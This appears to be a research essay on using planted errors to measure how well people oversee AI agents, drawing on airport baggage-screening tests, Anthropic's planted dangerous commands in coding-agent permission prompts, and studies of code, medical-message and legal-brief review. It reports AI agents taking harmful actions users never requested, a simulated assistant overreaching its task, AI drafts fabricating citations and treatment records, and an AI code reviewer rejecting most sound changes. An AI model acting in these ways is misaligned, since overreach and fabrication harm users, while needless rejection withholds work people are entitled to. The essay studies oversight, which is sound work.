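Records of actual harm are more informative but also limited. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, this figure does not give the share of harmful requests in ordinary use.

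A harmful approval does not prove that the operator trusted the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the user approved a prompt with no explanation of what the command would do to the files. A user who cannot understand a request may approve it to get on with the work.

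### Planted threats at airports

A planted error is a fault that a tester inserts into the work to see whether the operator catches it. The tester knows which items contain faults, so each item has a known right answer. Airports have used this method for decades to test baggage X-ray screeners.

Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has a limited time to report the threat. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), the screener then gets a message saying whether she caught a projected threat, missed one, or raised an alarm when the system had projected nothing.

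The main measure is the hit rate, the share of projected threats that a screener reports. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) cites earlier hit rates of 80% to 90% and reports an average of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before resuming work.

Projection also makes threats appear more often, which affects what share of them screeners catch. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and need more evidence before they report a threat.

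Signal detection theory shows why a low catch rate for rare faults can be reasonable. Suppose a baggage screener has a sensitivity (*d*′) of 2 and considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. Her best cutoff for flagging a bag catches 84% of threats if half the bags contain one, but only 17% if 2% do, with the same sensitivity. At airports, a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If it is 49 times as bad, the best cutoff at 2% again catches 84%. A low catch rate is therefore a mistake only if it is too low given the harm the faults would do.

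Screeners' performance also falls during a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which, when workload was high, the hit rate began to drop after ten minutes and then fell increasingly fast. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over that period.

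Some planted images are easy to recognise as planted. In the 2022 study, 51 screeners judged 34% of 600 projected images to have a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying where no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. If screeners always caught the unrealistic 34% and had an overall hit rate of 88%, they would have caught only 82% of the realistic images, and that lower rate is the better guide to how well they detect real threats.

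### Dangerous commands in a coding agent

Anthropic used planted errors to test whether people read an agent's permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no damage.

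The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had stopped. With so many testers, chance has little effect on their 13.6% rate, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%.

Anthropic published the test to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in a low human score. The conditions may have lowered that score, because the testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and had little to lose if a command deleted something. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual.

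Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they did so 3% of the time, as its customers do, they were about 4.5 times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a harmless one. That would mean they reviewed the commands, but poorly.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. They had also seen many harmless prompts, and even an optimal checker would check less after learning that faults are rare.

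### Faults in code, messages and legal briefs

In other recent experiments, reviewers have more to examine than a single command. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people built small Python functions with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed a visible test in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the supplied tests but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

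Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

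In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, 4 of which contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error in it.

epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. Some must therefore have edited a draft and left the error in. A log that counted edited drafts as properly reviewed would have missed these failures. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

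In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no software background supervise a simulated personal assistant. It took 18 actions in a day, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, so they could tell the two kinds apart fairly well.

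Williams argues that existing studies of legal AI measure how often the tools fail but not how likely anyone is to catch the failure. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. The filers missed or ignored these errors, but a catch rate can't be calculated without also knowing how many errors filers caught.

A planted-error test for lawyers would have to include omissions as well as false statements, because a lawyer could catch every planted fabrication and still miss most omissions. A reviewer can look up a fabricated case, but nothing in a brief points to a relevant case that the AI left out. As Williams notes, the reviewer can find such an omission only by redoing the research.

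### Catch rates and false rejections

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error, so a test also needs sound items to measure how often the reviewer wrongly rejects them. Recent tests of AI reviewers include both, and their results show how misleading a catch rate can be on its own.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested AI models that review AI-written scientific code. Its researchers planted 65 defects and added 69 changes with no planted defect. Each model caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached the AI review, and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 other changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects but also made the most false rejections, rejecting 58% of the changes with no planted defect. At that rate, it would refuse about 574 of the 990 harmless requests in the example of 1,000.

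Some of those rejections may have been right, because a change with no planted defect can still contain a natural one, and most of the objections identified real weaknesses in the code or its tests. To avoid counting an objection to something else as a catch, the researchers also had a model check whether the reviewer had rejected each defective change for the right reason. The reviewer had done so in 44 of 46 cases.

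Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it could search for the citations. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right, was 55.0%, which implies that about 41% of its warnings were right. At that rate, a lawyer relying on it would make more than half her follow-up checks on sound citations.

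### From a missed error to overtrust

Missing a planted error is evidence of overtrust only if the operator would have caught it had she trusted the AI less. Several features of a test can make this doubtful, including how often errors appear in it.

| Test | How common the planted faults were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt in a session | 13.6% |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 drafts | 25% to 35% |
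| Dissanayake and colleagues | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 with visible failures | 39% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

People caught a larger share of faults in the tests where faults were more common, as research on rarity would predict, but the tests differ in so many other ways that this could be a coincidence. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of silent defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the choice of faults can change a catch rate more than any of the differences in the table.

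Real errors may also be easier or harder to spot than planted ones. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted hospital notes that found one real fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who used the draft removed it, and the least experienced did not. One error is too few for a general conclusion, but it occurred in 2% of the drafts, compared with 22% in Biro and colleagues' test.

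The realism of planted errors matters most when an employer uses them to estimate how many real harmful requests got through. Suppose operators catch 40% of the planted errors and stop 6 real harmful requests. If they are as likely to catch a real one as a planted one, there were about 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 real ones, and 9 got through. If they are half as likely, a 20% catch rate, there were about 30, and 24 got through.

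If planted errors are as rare as real ones, there are too few to judge a single operator. If an operator sees ten in a month and catches four, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate is about 12% to 74%. Adding ten planted errors to 1,000 requests would also double the number of harmful requests in the earlier example, which might make her more careful. Pooling results from many operators gives a usable estimate of the group's catch rate with fewer planted errors per operator.

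Operators who suspect a test behave differently. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said the results made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have helped. Airports tell screeners about planted items to keep them alert. An employer who wants to measure how carefully people normally work has to keep the timing of tests secret, and even then the result will reflect how people work when they know a test is possible.

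An operator may also approve a planted action because she wants it. In Yan's experiment, among people asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Both actions went beyond the task, but many people would welcome the phone call. Approval also depended on the interface. Another group first set general rules, mostly telling the assistant to check with them. When it did, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. The two groups saw different sets of prompts, but the gap remained after adjusting for which actions people saw.

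The most detailed evidence on why people miss faults comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, who traced what participants did in each of the 43 failures:

| Where the review failed | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
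| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Of the 43 failures, the 29 in the first two rows could reflect overtrust, haste or not knowing what to test. In the other 14, people had looked for specific faults, so too little suspicion is a less likely explanation. More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, with beginners fixing 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and not worth more effort, which is a judgement about the task rather than the agent.

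A follow-up can separate some of these causes. The researcher could again show the operator the item containing the fault she missed, tell her something is wrong, and give her plenty of time. If she still cannot find the fault, she lacks the skill or the information. If she finds it easily, the researcher can test for haste by giving other operators the same fault with fewer prompts or more time.

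The researcher also needs to ask the operator beforehand how many of the agent's next 1,000 requests will be harmful. If the operator correctly answers 10 but still approves a dangerous command without reading it, the problem is her checking. It would be false to tell her that the agent is less reliable than she thinks, and it wouldn't explain which requests she needs to read.
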